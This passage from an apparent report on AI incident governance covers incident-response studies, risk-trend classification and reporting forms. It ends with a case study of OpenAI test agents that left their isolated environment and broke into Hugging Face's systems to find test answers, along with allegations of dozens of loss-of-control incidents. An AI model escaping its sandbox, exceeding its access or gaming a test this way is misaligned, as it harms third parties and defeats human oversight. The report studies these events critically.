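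The shortage of public evidence is also a finding: even after a failure becomes public, outsiders usually can't tell whether the company was monitoring the system. A fairer test will be possible once the EU's high-risk rules apply in December 2027. For each incident involving a high-risk system, researchers could then ask the provider for its monitoring plan and results from before the incident.

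### What organisations do after a failure

Popchanovska and colleagues compared what frameworks contain with what people reportedly do after incidents. They started from the 23 categories in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, which came entirely from published documents, and looked for responses those categories did not capture well.

The researchers took 9,705 entries from the three databases, each represented by one news article. A language model listed the actions that people took after the incident, and found none in 2,803 articles. It then gave each of the 6,893 entries in the final set up to five labels. The researchers added nine subcategories, which brought the taxonomy to 32 subcategories in eight categories.

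| Response | Share of entries, depending on the database |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 13–16% |
| Training and support for staff, users or victims | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

Between 77% and 81% of entries contained at least one of the added responses. The share that frameworks overlook is smaller, because some additions, such as investigation, only divide existing categories more finely. The more important additions are responses by courts, regulators and markets, because frameworks written for companies tend to list what a company can plan for itself. Air Canada said it would update its chatbot but did not grant the refund until the tribunal intervened. A company that plans only for technical repairs would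 be unprepared for much of what follows a public failure.

News coverage probably exaggerates the role of the courts, because lawsuits are public and an engineer's correction to a chatbot's instructions rarely makes the news. It underreports denial, because a company that stays silent may never prompt an article.

#### How far the labels can be trusted

Two people independently labelled 300 entries. Of the labels that either person gave an entry, both gave 66% (the Jaccard index). They chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of entries. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.76, which is good for a task with 32 options. The model agreed with each person more closely than the two people agreed with each other.

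However, the people and the model saw only the subcategory names, without the definitions or the rules for telling similar subcategories apart. The test therefore shows that they understood the names similarly, but not that they followed the taxonomy's definitions.

Extracting the actions from the articles introduced other errors. In a check of 375 extracted statements, a second model judged 87% faithful to the article. Most of the unfaithful statements left out a qualification or the name of the person making a claim, so a company's claim could be presented as fact. Some entries weren't responses, such as one in which an executive told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you," which the model labelled as denial.

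Popchanovska and colleagues state that they recorded what people reportedly did or promised, not whether it worked. A company can use their figures to help decide which situations to rehearse, but not to show that an investigation or a shutdown reduced harm.

### Whether more incidents mean more danger

The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI is becoming more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these explanations. An analyst first defines a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period.

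Each month, the bank might count the conversations about fees in which its chatbot wrongly promises a refund. Suppose it found 10 in 10,000 conversations before the update and 60 in 20,000 afterwards. Mistakes rose sixfold but conversations only doubled, so the chatbot had become three times as likely to make one.

The analyst then classifies the trend by comparing harm per use with exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm:

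| Classification | Harm per use | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or steady |
| Mitigating | Falling or steady | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or steady | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or steady |
| Unclassifiable | Evidence too weak, or trends too small to distinguish | Same |

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The trend still counts as "mitigating" because the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two to 12, which alone would suggest a rapidly worsening problem.

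The estimates are rough. They extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and the share of bad responses comes from conversations that OpenAI considered challenging, so the totals may be too high. In the researchers' model, "mitigating" has a probability of only 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, since attackers don't publish failed attempts.

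This method fills a gap in the frameworks, because the EU's monitoring rules require companies to analyse data but don't specify how. It would probably work better inside a company than on public records, since a bank, for example, knows how many conversations its chatbot has.

### Conflicting definitions and report forms

People can't compare incident counts if they disagree about what an incident is. Suppose a bank's chatbot wrongly promises a customer a refund, and an employee corrects the error before the customer spends any money. This near miss could qualify for the AIID, which accepts near harm. The OECD would at most call it a hazard, because its definition of an incident requires actual harm. AIAAIC includes potential harm, but only if the event becomes public. The event would not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident or California's definition of a critical safety incident.

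*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also raises the question of where one incident ends and another begins. If a faulty model misleads customers at a hundred banks, that could count as one incident, a hundred or several thousand. A regulator looking for common causes might prefer to count one incident, whereas someone estimating the damage would need to count the customers. Both counts are valid, but a database that mixes them will produce meaningless trends.

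The forms for reporting incidents differ too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares three:

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Product identity and software version | Context of use, autonomy, interacting systems | System cards, model cards and datasheets |
| The cause | Brief at first, with the root cause in a final report | Detailed categories, such as human error or overreliance | Detailed categories |
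| The harm | Focuses on affected users | Covers many groups, including children and businesses | Adds how often harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |

The Commission's form would help an investigator identify which version of the model the bank was using in May. The OECD's would be better for a fault arising between several agents, because it collects information about interacting systems. A combined form could cover both, but a small company might struggle to complete it while trying to stop the harm. Requiring a short first report and more detail later seems sensible, if someone makes sure the later report is filed.

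Even dates can be unclear. The Commission asks when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but doesn't formally define these events. The end could mean when engineers fix the system or when the last victim receives compensation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to fill in such a form. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents left their isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

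| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes an affected internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
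| 19 July | A third alert prompts another investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

#### Who detected it

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own systems, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But Reuters' sources said that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was contained, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

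The dates largely reconcile these accounts. OpenAI's monitoring had picked up suspicious activity before the break-in, but its staff did not realize their agents were involved until four days after Hugging Face's announcement. In its later technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Under a coding scheme like the one Mumtaz and colleagues used, this incident could count as detected internally or externally. If a coder chose "internally", OpenAI would get credit for monitoring, although the main failure was in how its staff responded to the alerts.

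#### Who investigated it

Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. However, Greenblatt (2026) notes in the same report that OpenAI had limited the scope to 7 to 13 July. That excluded the 27 June decision to let the test continue, which matters most for judging how OpenAI handles incidents.

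METR has since called for fuller access in such cases. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

#### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. This was quick, but the response time could arguably be measured from an earlier alert.

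OpenAI's legal duties are less clear. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that the EU AI Act may not have required the report OpenAI filed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The law's uncertain reporting threshold has already mattered in another case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI sent no formal report about the separate "RubyGems" incident, although the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

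The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

California's Attorney General announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, even a complete database of public reports would have contained only about a third of them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, so the true share could be smaller.

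#### Which steps the frameworks would have covered

Each type of framework deals with some part of this incident, at least on paper:

| Type of framework | Steps it would have covered | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk management framework | Monitoring, switching systems off, recovery and communication, all in outline | Which alert should stop a test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Internal audits of how the company manages AI; a plan for telling users | Warning a victim that wasn't a user of the system |
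| ALTAI | Preparation, through questions about a stop button and reports from outsiders | What to do once an incident begins |
| Audit before launch, such as SMACTR | A review of risks before release | Internal tests of a model that the company never planned to release |
| Scheme for recording evidence | Investigation, by preserving what the agents did | When someone must act on the records |
| Frontier safety framework | Escalation and containment, as far as the company commits to them | Outside checks on whether staff escalated in time |
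| Incident-reporting law | A report to a public authority, if the event meets the definition | Detection, containment and a direct warning to Hugging Face |

The model responsible for most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an audit triggered by a launch might never have examined it. Frameworks that define monitoring as a post-release activity could also miss harm that a model causes during testing.

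OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff investigated and let the test continue. A rule requiring staff to pause any test in which agents were acting outside their assigned task, and to tell a named senior manager, might have helped more than another monitoring tool.
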